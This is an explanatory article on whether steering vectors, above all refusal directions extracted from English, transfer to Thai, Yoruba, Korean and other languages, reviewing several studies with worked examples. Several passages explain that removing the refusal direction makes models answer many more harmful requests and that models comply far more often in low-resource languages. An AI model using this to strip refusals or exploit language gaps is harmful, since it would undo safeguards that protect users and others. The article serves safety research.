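# Whether steering vectors extracted in one language work in others

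## How a steering vector is made, applied and tested in a second language

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Adding the vector during generation shifts some behaviour, for example by making the model refuse more requests or write more cheerfully. Researchers have extracted most steering vectors from English text, although many of the models they work on can read and write dozens of languages. A vector that makes a model more cautious in English is a poor safeguard if its effect fades when a user writes in Javanese. Only experiments in the second language can show whether the effect fades, and by how much.

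In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in Thai and twelve other languages besides English. They gave three chat models 572 harmful requests and measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For the Thai versions, the rate was 21.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5% in Gemma-2-9B, all well above the rates for the English originals. They then computed a vector from English requests alone and added it inside the models while the models responded in Thai and the other languages. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most of these languages. To judge this result, we need to know what they added, where they added it, and whether a vector made from Thai would have worked better.

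### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that is small by current standards, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of the tokens before it to compute an update, which it adds to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are the activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

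Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add a vector to the stream between two layers and let the remaining layers process the sum. Thai and English text pass through the same layers as vectors of the same length (1,600 numbers, for example), so a vector extracted in one language can always be added in the other. For it to have a sensible effect there, the two languages need to share internal representations, and independent evidence suggests that they do.

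### From examples to a vector

The usual way to extract a steering vector is difference in means. One collects examples that show a trait and examples that lack it, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

For refusal, Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, and 128 harmless ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Both groups are in English, so most of what marks the text as English should drop out, which is one reason to hope that the vector will work in other languages. But if the harmful requests happen to be shorter or blunter than the harmless ones, v will also contain some shortness and bluntness, which the model may not represent the same way in Thai. *Language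 Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) instead takes the difference between activations for two languages to obtain a vector for the language itself.

To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the trait. Removing a direction v means subtracting the activation h's component along v, so that later layers can't use it.

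Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests leave activations of (3, 4) and (5, 6) at the chosen layer, with mean (4, 5). Two harmless ones leave (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), and its norm, or length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A new request has h = (2, 1), which is nearer to the harmless pair. Adding the vector with α = 0.5 gives (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3), which is much closer to the activations that go with refusal. With α = −0.5 the result is (0.5, −1), which is further from them than h was. Removing the vector's direction from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along (3, 4). In real models, Wang and colleagues, following earlier work on English, add the refusal vector at a single layer but remove it at every layer, presumably because any layer left alone could write the direction back in.

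This recipe was developed within about two years. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent, a step-by-step optimisation, to search for a "steering vector" that would make a frozen GPT-2 reproduce one given sentence. They had to repeat the search for every sentence. They also averaged the vectors for 100 positive reviews and for 100 negative ones, and found that adding the difference between the two averages could flip the sentiment of a new review, with some loss of fluency at higher strengths. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the search in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, and added the rescaled difference to the activations for another prompt.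 A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a broader programme in *Representation Engineering* for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The resulting vectors shifted the answers of Llama 2 chat models to multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. The main experiments in all four papers used English text.

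### Settings that travel with the vector

To use difference in means, the experimenter has to choose the contrast examples, the layer, the token position and α. All four choices are normally based on English results.

Panickssery and colleagues wrote their examples as questions with two answers, A and B. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, and the activation is taken at that letter. They tried the vectors at every layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The best layer was 13 in the smaller of their two chat models and usually 14 or 15 in the larger. Large values of α degraded the text, so they kept to a moderate range. Turner and colleagues also tuned layer and strength. Their vector for the topic of weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, where it raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

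Wang and colleagues' procedure shows how much the choice of vector can depend on language. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and each of the last few token positions after the user's instruction. They tested each candidate by removing it, discarded any whose removal disturbed the model's general output too much, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which in English is usually "I". Thai refusals begin differently, so a vector chosen for its effect on "I" has not been tested in Thai.

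When an English vector fails in Thai, the problem may be the direction itself or only a setting, such as the layer. For example, the harmfulness of a request might become detectable in the model's activations two layers later in Thai than in English. There is a little evidence that the best layers and token positions carry over between languages. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the best vectors for English and for Chinese came from neighbouring layers and token positions in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. But English and Chinese, along with code, make up most of that model's training data, so this result gives little reason to expect the same for a language that barely appears in the data.

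Alpha is the harder setting to get right. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present in the activation. In the two-number example, a push of α = 0.5 moved (2, 1) close to refusal. If the same request in Thai started at (0, −1), the same push would move it only to (1.5, 1), still among the harmless requests. The English vector would then seem weak in Thai even though its direction was good.

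Some studies retune steering in the target language. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words, then chose the set of layers that gave the highest success in each target language. Their results for the English vector therefore reflect some tuning in the target language, and a developer who tunes everything in English should expect the same success or less.

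### Reading, pointing and steering

Studies of several languages make three different claims about traits and vectors, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One claim is that a trait can be read from the activations in both languages. To test this, researchers train a simple classifier on the activations and check whether it separates, for instance, true statements from false ones in English and then in Thai. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it at that point when it writes its reply. Zou and colleagues insist that accurate reading is evidence of correlation, and that establishing a cause requires stimulating or suppressing the activity and comparing the outcome with a baseline. They add that whatever works best for reading a concept may fail to control it.

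Another claim is that the vectors of the two languages point the same way. To test this, one extracts a vector from each language, say English and Thai, and computes their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). With an English vector of (3, 4), a Thai vector of (1.5, 2) gives a cosine of 1 and one of (4, −3) gives 0. A high cosine is encouraging, but it doesn't measure length. The Thai vector (1.5, 2) is half as long as the English one, so adding the English vector at α = 1 moves a Thai activation twice the distance that separates refused from answered requests in Thai. That may be so far that the model no longer produces sensible text.

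A steering vector can still have an effect when the cosine is moderate. If the Thai vector is (5, 0), its cosine with (3, 4) is 0.6. Adding (3, 4) then moves the activation 3 units along the Thai direction and 4 units perpendicular to it. A larger α would increase both movements.

An English steering vector transfers if it changes the model's behaviour in the other language, and only generating text in that language can test this. Laurent and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the English sentiment vector produced the target sentiment in 66.4% of English continuations but only 7.5% of Sundanese and 4.7% of Javanese ones, even though the sentiment vectors of different languages were well aligned.

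Deciding what counts as a change of behaviour also takes care when the experimenters may not speak the language. Wang and colleagues translated every reply back into English and used an automatic classifier to detect refusals. Laurent and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the sentiment and a second program identify the language, and they counted a success only when both the sentiment and the language were right. The language check matters because a vector from English might simply make the model reply in English, and a cheerful English reply would be no evidence about steering in Javanese.

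### The own-language comparison

Suppose the English vector has been through all this and does rather little in some target language. There are two quite different explanations. The English direction may be a poor match for that language, or the language may be hard to steer by any vector, because the model handles it badly or hardly represents the trait in it. To tell them apart one needs an own-language vector, extracted from the target language itself and tested on the same prompts. The transfer ratio puts the two effects together:

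transfer ratio = effect of the English vector in the target language ÷ effect of that language's own vector

"Effect" means the change from the unsteered model. The following numbers are invented, and give the percentage of replies with a positive tone.

| Language | No vector | English vector | Own-language vector | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 60 | 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15 |
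| C | 20 | 26 | 28 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |

The English vector gains six points in both language B and language C, but a study that reported only those gains would miss an important difference between the two. A vector made from examples in B gains 40 points there, so the English vector misses most of the possible effect, and collecting examples in B would be worthwhile. In C, even a vector made from examples in that language gains only eight points, so the English vector already achieves three quarters of the possible effect. The limit in C is the model's grasp of the language, which more contrast examples won't improve.

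*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a ratio of this form for a slightly different purpose. It moves vectors between a smaller and a larger model, divides the transferred vector's performance by the native vector's, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For transfer between languages, a cap of 1 would hide cases where the transferred vector outperforms the native one. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that vectors from other languages matched or beat the native vector in many English, Spanish and German settings but were consistently weaker in Bengali.

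The ratio can mislead when the own-language effect is close to zero, because a point or two of noise can change it drastically. It can also hide differences between vectors when a strong intervention is used on an easy target. Gemma-2-9B answered only 4.5% of the harmful requests in Thai without steering, so no vector could lower compliance by more than 4.5 points. A good vector and a mediocre one may both reduce compliance to zero and give a ratio of 1. Smaller values of α would show the difference between them. The own-language vector can also be a poor baseline, because in many languages its examples are machine-translated. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and scoring the similarity of meaning, and got 91 out of 100 for Dutch but 72 for Yoruba. A vector made from worse translations will tend to have a smaller effect, which makes the English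 vector look better by comparison.

Some studies do not compare the transferred vector with one extracted in the target language. Laurent and colleagues compare an English vector, which they call monolingual, with one pooled from eleven languages. Their Javanese result therefore cannot show whether English was a bad source for Javanese or Llama-3.2 was a bad model for it.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

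A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. As *Structural Silence* (2026) recounts, developers gather most of their training text from the web, so languages with a large online presence get better models. Those models attract users and investment, which lead to still more data. Researchers have several ways of ranking languages by available text, and the rankings do not always agree.

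The study of transfer between models estimated each language's share of web text by running a language classifier over the sentences in a sample of web pages. It found that steering towards the more frequent languages transferred better between models.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, and its classification is still in use. The classes are based on how many labelled datasets a language has in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it has, as a stand-in for unlabelled text. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. Korean and Russian are in class 4, Indonesian and Bengali in class 3, and Zulu and Lao in class 2. Class 0, for languages with practically no digital text, contains 2,191 of the nearly 2,500 languages counted,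 with about a billion speakers in total.

Steering studies often use rougher tiers. Laurent and colleagues class English, German, Chinese and Japanese as high-resource, Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque as mid-resource, and Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese as low-resource. Wang and colleagues group Polish, Thai and Yoruba as "mid- and low-resource" without saying which are which. A finding about "low-resource languages" in one paper may therefore concern languages that would count as mid-resource in another. How well steering works ought to depend on how much of the language was in the model's training data, but neither Wikipedia counts nor web samples measure that directly.

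A language's resource level is also distinct from whether it is safety-aligned, meaning that the model refuses most harmful requests in it without any intervention. The two often go together, but Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.0% of the harmful requests in Japanese, a class 5 language, and only 10.0% of the same requests in Thai.

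## Why a vector from English can act on text in another language

A vector computed from English can change how a model responds in Thai, even though a Thai request and its English original use different scripts and have no words in common. The usual explanation is that the model converts both requests into similar internal representations before it does most of its processing, so a vector added at that stage acts on what those representations share.

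### From words to meaning and back

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B the French opening *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), and the model continued with *eau* ("water"). They describe a common account of how a model produces the next token. The early layers combine tokens into units that stand for concepts, such as a boat. The middle layers work on these concepts, for example by recalling facts about them. The late layers turn the result into a token of the output language.

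If this is right, adding a vector for animals in the middle layers changes what the sentence will be about, and the late layers put the new topic into French as they would have put the old one. If the same vector were added near the last layer, it would act directly on the choice of French tokens, and because it was made from English text, it might simply make English words more likely.

Measurements of activations fit this account fairly well. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that inputs with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in the intermediate layers. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, plotted the activations of Gemma 2 9B for 50 reading-comprehension questions in several languages. In the early layers, the points were grouped by language. Between layers 18 and 38 the groups mostly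 overlapped, and in the final layers they separated again, into Latin and non-Latin scripts. The points for Yoruba were the last to move towards the others and never fully overlapped with them. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models towards a chosen output language, also finds most language-specific representations in the later layers, roughly 16 to 32.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes one such experiment, which found that models encode the language of an answer separately from its content and determine the language earlier in the network. An English vector may well be added after the model has determined that the answer will be in French, for example. The vector can still work as long as it can change the content without changing the language.

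Schut and colleagues found a similar separation for facts. They blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch in varying proportions, then let the model continue. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed with the proportions. All the models were biased towards answering in English.

However, naming a capital is a simple task. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which traced how shared representations form during training, also used a simple task. It cautions that these representations may behave differently in open-ended generation, which is what most steering is meant for.

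### A neutral space or an English one

Researchers disagree about how a model's middle layers represent different languages. One view is that the layers use a shared space that is neutral between languages, so English *cat* and Dutch *kat* produce the same activation. Another, often called the English-pivot hypothesis, is that the shared space is closest to English, or to whichever language dominates the training data, and that the model maps other languages into it with some loss. Schut and colleagues also consider a third possibility, that the model works in a separate space for each input language. Which vectors should steer best depends on which of these views is right.

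| Vector extracted from | Neutral space | English-centred space | Separate spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | as good as any other | best | weak |
| The target language | as good as any other | weaker than English | best |
| A third language | as good as any other | weaker than English, but better the closer its representations are to English | weak, but better if it resembles the target |

In an English-centred space, a vector has no advantage from being extracted in the same language as the text it steers. A Dutch vector could steer Mandarin text better than a Mandarin vector does if the model represents Dutch closer to English.

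These predictions concern vectors for traits and topics. A vector for a language itself should work best in that language whichever version is true, because it encodes what sets the language apart, so results for such vectors don't settle the question about traits. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, own-language vectors did best on mathematics questions. With all vectors rescaled to the same norm, average accuracy was 65.87% for the language's own vector, 63.59% for the nearest language's vector, 62.43% for a random one and 62.10% for the farthest language's.

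### The word-choice experiment

Schut and colleagues tested trait-like vectors by steering models towards particular words. They used Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B and Mixtral-8x22B, which range from Aya, trained on 23 languages, to Gemma, trained mainly on English. For each of 72 target words, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences containing the word and ten prompts, in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected them. The prompts leave room for steering. For example, "They adopted a" can continue with *animal* or *daughter*.

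The vector for a word was the difference between activations for sentences containing it and activations for a contrasting set. The experimenters contrasted *good* with *bad*, and they contrasted words without a natural opposite, such as *thermodynamics*, with a general set of sentences. They added this vector to a second one that pushed towards the desired output language. They used five held-out words to choose the strengths, 5 for the word vector and 10 for the language vector, and reported results for the best layers. A trial succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word and was free of stuttering and incoherence.

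English vectors generally had the highest success rates, outperforming vectors extracted from the output language. This goes against both the neutral version and the separate-spaces version. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would have performed about equally well in a universal space, so the models must select these words in a space close to English.

They also examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to a middle layer's activation and shows the resulting word. While Llama wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, its middle layers gave "water", "lake" and "sun". No English equivalent appeared before small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. When the models generated Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the inner layers for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which had the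 broadest training.

### Could English simply give cleaner vectors?

Inferring that the space is English because English vectors work best assumes that the vectors from all five languages are equally good estimates of what they are meant to capture, and they may not be. The models have seen much more English than any other language, so they probably represent English sentences more consistently. English words also split into fewer tokens, and a concept spread over several tokens may be harder to capture in an average. In Llama, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English and slightly over 2 in Dutch, French and German; in Mixtral, they average 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. Ten sentences per word are also too few to average out much noise.

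A language-neutral space can produce both the similarity measured between vectors from different languages and the advantage of English vectors. Suppose the space has a single true direction for "animal", and every extracted vector is this direction plus some independent noise. If the English vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction and the Dutch vector has a cosine of 0.84, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.80. This is roughly what Schut and colleagues measured between topic vectors from different languages. The English vector would also steer Dutch text better than the Dutch one, because 0.95 of its length lies along the true direction, compared with 0.84.

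Other results from the experiment don't settle the matter. English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which would be expected either if they were cleaner or if the space were centred on English. Including the matching language vector made the topic vectors of different languages more similar, so part of the difference between them is systematic rather than noise. This is evidence against a fully neutral space, but it doesn't show that English is at the centre.

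The scoring may also have helped English a little. Fourteen of the Dutch target words and about as many of the French ones have the same spelling in English, and the success criterion did not check the language of the rest of the sentence. But none of the German or Mandarin target words do, so this could not explain an advantage for English in those languages.

A more decisive test would extract the non-English vectors from many more examples. If noise is the problem, they should then work as well as the English vectors, but if the space is centred on English, they should still work less well.

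Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, come closer to such a test, with 150 sentence pairs per language. They extracted vectors for negation from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese in six models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and added them to the source sentence while the model translated it. A vector succeeded if it turned a sentence such as "He is happy with the price" into its negation, or the reverse, and left the rest of the content intact. When vectors were applied to a language other than their own, the average success rate ranged across models from 80.0% to 95.1% for adding negation and from 79.7% to 94.7% for removing it. Most vectors worked well in most languages, which is consistent with the languages largely sharing one representation space.

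The English vector still did better in some cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the Vietnamese vector added negation to 83.0% of Vietnamese sentences, and the English vector did so in at least 93%. The comparison is not quite even, however, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and token position using English data, and each vector kept the α that suited its own language. In the main experiments, the model translated all the non-English sentences into English, so the results are stronger evidence that languages share representations when the model reads them than when it writes them, though varying the output language made little difference in a separate check.

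### Larger models depend less on English

If a model works best when its activations are close to those for English, pushing them towards English should help it answer questions in other languages. Lim and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They took the average difference between the activations for 50 questions in English and for the same questions in another language, and added it at the last token of new multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2 2B became more accurate and its answers agreed more with those it gave in English, while pushing the opposite way made it noticeably worse. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) report similar gains from vectors they trained instead of averaging. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 19.6% to 22.9% in Llama2-7B and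 from 32.6% to 38.6% in Aya23-8B.

The larger models in Lim and colleagues' experiment benefited less from steering. For Qwen 2.5 32B, results on two of the three benchmarks suggested that steering could make answers more consistent with English but less accurate. The logit lens also showed a difference between smaller and larger models. In the middle layers of the smallest models, the English wording of the answer choices was more probable than the wording in the prompt's language. In Gemma 2 27B, the wording in the prompt's language was more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on subspaces belonging to individual languages, which is close to the separate-spaces version.

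This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may appear. Lim and colleagues suggest that the large models may have had little room to improve, or that their representations may be less linear and so respond less to adding a vector. The vector in their study also changes the language in which the model processes text, so a vector for refusal or sentiment might still transfer in a model that doesn't benefit from being pushed towards English. The English advantage in word choice also appeared in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

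The two studies seem to conflict on Gemma 2 27B. Schut and colleagues found it the most English-centred of their four models, while Lim and colleagues found that it worked mostly in the language of the prompt. They used different measures. Schut and colleagues checked whether an English equivalent appeared among the decoded words, and Lim and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole answers in two languages.

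Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show that how much English appears in a model's activations depends on how it is measured. They applied several probes to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found considerably more English with the plain logit lens than with a version trained to correct for differences between middle and final layers, or with a probe that ignores words and checks which language's typical activations each activation most resembles. They argue that the final step, which converts activations into words, itself favours English. If so, decoding "water" in the middle of a French sentence is poor evidence that the model is working in English, because a fairly neutral activation might decode to the same word. This criticism does not apply to the steering results, which don't depend on decoding the middle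 layers.

### What partial alignment does to a push

For steering, it matters less which language the space resembles than how much of the English vector lies along the direction that controls the behaviour in the target language. As in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, a push along the English direction splits into two parts. For a cosine of c and a push of length 1, they are:

- c along the target language's direction
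- √(1 − c²) at right angles to it

Adding a unit-length English vector that has a cosine of 0.9 with the target language's vector moves the activation 0.90 along the target direction and 0.44 perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.4, the activation moves 0.40 along that direction and 0.92 perpendicular to it. The table also gives the steering strength α needed to raise the movement along the target direction to 1, and the size of the perpendicular movement at that strength.

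| Cosine | Along the target's direction | Off it | α needed for a full push | Off-direction push at that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 2.29 |

At a cosine of 0.4, getting the full effect also produces an unwanted push more than twice as large as the wanted one, which may change other behaviours or spoil the text. A cosine of 0.4 is still far from chance, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. In the limiting case, which Laurent and colleagues describe for sentiment, the direction in a low-resource language is disjoint from the English one and the English vector will fail. Refusal directions in safety-aligned languages, by contrast, are nearly parallel, so little of the push should be lost.

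A mismatch between the English direction and the target language's direction matters more when removing a direction than when adding one, because removal has no coefficient α that can be increased to compensate. If an activation lies along the target language's direction, removing the English direction leaves 1 − c² of its squared length, where c is the cosine between the two directions. That is 19% when the cosine is 0.9 and 84% when it is 0.4.

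The calculation mainly assumes that the target language's own vector is the direction that controls the behaviour. If that vector is a noisy estimate, the cosine measures how well two estimates agree, which may have little to do with how well either works. In the example with noise, the English and Dutch vectors have a cosine of 0.80, so the calculation gives a transfer ratio of 0.80, but the actual ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.13.

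It also assumes that the two vectors have the same length, which is false for some sentiment vectors, and that the effect grows in proportion to the push. Behaviour often changes only past a threshold. The negation vectors of different languages had cosines of only 0.48 to 0.82, yet most of them flipped most sentences at values of α between 2 and 6. Pushes of that size may be enough to reverse a sentence even when only half of each acts along the target language's own vector.

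Finally, the cosine depends on how one measures angles. In some models, a few positions in the residual stream have enormous values that can dominate the result, so Nguyen and colleagues set them to zero in the Gemma models before comparing directions. More generally, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) argues that concepts that can vary independently correspond to roughly perpendicular directions only under a suitable inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths. The ordinary dot product, which most steering studies use, may not be suitable.

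## Refusal in languages where the model already refuses

Research on refusal across languages starts from a finding about English. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. But steering with these directions had much the same effect, so a single vector is still a reasonable way to make a model refuse more.

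Wang and colleagues considered two hypotheses about whether the English direction has the same effect in other languages. The weaker, English-centric hypothesis is that a direction from English works in other languages, but directions from those languages may not transfer. The stronger hypothesis, universality, is that a direction from any language the model handles well should work about equally well. One would expect universality if the model's middle layers use a language-neutral space.

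### The PolyRefuse data

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, PolyRefuse, by running existing English requests through Google Translate. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The translations are in German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Every language has the same 572 harmful test requests, so a difference in results between Dutch and Korean cannot come from the content of the requests, unless the translation changed it.

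Before extracting a vector, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model showed no tendency to refuse, because the vector was meant to capture refusal. In Yoruba this probably removed much of the data. They also identified how refusals begin in each language. German refusals start with "Ich", for example, but when Llama-3.1-8B refuses Yoruba requests, it starts with the English word "I", which suggests that it often switches to English to refuse.

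WildGuard, the model used to classify the translated replies, labelled each one as a refusal or as compliance, but a compliant reply is not necessarily harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma-2-9B, with its refusals disabled, was asked for a social media campaign to shame overweight people and instead wrote one encouraging people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues count such replies as compliance and report that they are fairly rare.

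The choice of judge can also matter a good deal in Yoruba. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They found that Gemma-2-9B refused 66.6% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, whereas the compliance rate in the original study implies 43.4%. Their judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples, but it more often mistook a non-refusal for a refusal than the reverse, which may explain part of the difference.

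### Which languages count as safety-aligned

The baseline compliance rates of Wang and colleagues, in percent, show how often three models answered the harmful requests without any steering:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
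| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The study has no cut-off for calling a language safety-aligned, and Yoruba is the only one classified as misaligned. Korean counts as aligned in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model answers 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean. The next rate above that is 56.6%, for Yoruba in Gemma-2-9B, so the study has no case in which a model answers, say, 40% of harmful requests. All its findings about misaligned languages come from Yoruba.

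### Adding the refusal vector

Wang and colleagues extracted refusal vectors from English, German and Thai and added each one to the activations of the three models, at a single layer and at every token position. All three vectors reduced compliance to zero or nearly zero in most languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the English vector reduced it to exactly 0% in most languages. Removing the direction made the models answer many more harmful requests in every language, which is further evidence that the direction helps cause refusal.

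Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are harder tests than Gemma-2-9B, because both answered more than a fifth of the requests in Japanese and Korean. Compliance was usually near zero in these models too.

In German and Thai, the English vector did about as well as the language's own vector, so the transfer ratio was near 1. But because compliance was already at or close to zero, this supports universality only in a practical sense. A vector from any of the three languages worked well enough in the others, though not necessarily equally well.

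Yoruba was the exception. The English vector reduced compliance in Gemma-2-9B from 58% to 28% (the baseline measurement above gives 56.6%), and the German and Thai vectors also left more compliance in Yoruba than in other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce in a language where the concept of safety alignment does not exist. That seems too strong for Gemma-2-9B, because the English vector stopped about half of the harmful answers, which was its largest effect in that model in percentage points. The experiment did not include a Yoruba vector, so it is unclear whether a poor match with English explains the remaining 28%.

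The source language also matters. Vectors extracted from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports similar failures for Bashkir and Tajik, though not for Belarusian. This is roughly what one would expect from difference in means, because if a model seldom refuses in a language, its activations for harmful requests contain little refusal to average.

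All these rates are for harmful requests. A vector that made a model refuse everything would also score 0%, so the results don't show how many harmless requests a steered model would refuse, which matters for a safeguard.

### Nearly parallel directions

To explain why the vectors transfer, Wang and colleagues compared their directions. They computed the cosine similarity between one language's refusal direction, taken from the layer and token position where they had extracted it, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests in another language, at every layer and each token position after the instruction. The similarity was consistently high, and they describe the directions as approximately parallel. The similarity peaked near the source vector's layer, around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. The position of the peak suggests that a layer chosen on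 English data will be a reasonable choice for these other languages.

A different kind of model gave similar results. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They computed a direction for harmfulness in each of English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and about 0.95 among the Indian-language directions.

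The directions were nearly the same but differed in length, however. The difference between harmful and harmless requests had a norm of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Multiplying each norm by its cosine with the English direction gives the average gap between activations for harmful and harmless requests along that direction. The gap is about 20 to 22 for an Indian language, which is 53% to 60% of the gap in English.

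Directions may not be parallel in languages with much less training data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models. For literally translated requests at layer 16, eleven of the twelve cosines were between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

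Oppong and colleagues did not steer with the vectors, so their figures don't show what the English vector would do in Hausa. The figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who scored requests by how far their activations lie along a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. In every language they tested, including Amharic, harmful requests tended to score higher than harmless ones, well beyond chance. But Oppong and colleagues found a cosine of −0.15 between the Amharic and English vectors in Llama, which means that harmful Amharic requests score lower on average than harmless ones along the English vector. The two studies used different requests, layers and source directions, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

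### Separation between harmful and harmless requests

Models answer more harmful requests in Korean than in English, even if the refusal directions in the two languages are parallel. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. When they plotted the activations, harmful and harmless requests formed distinct clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful requests that the model answered lay between the clusters.

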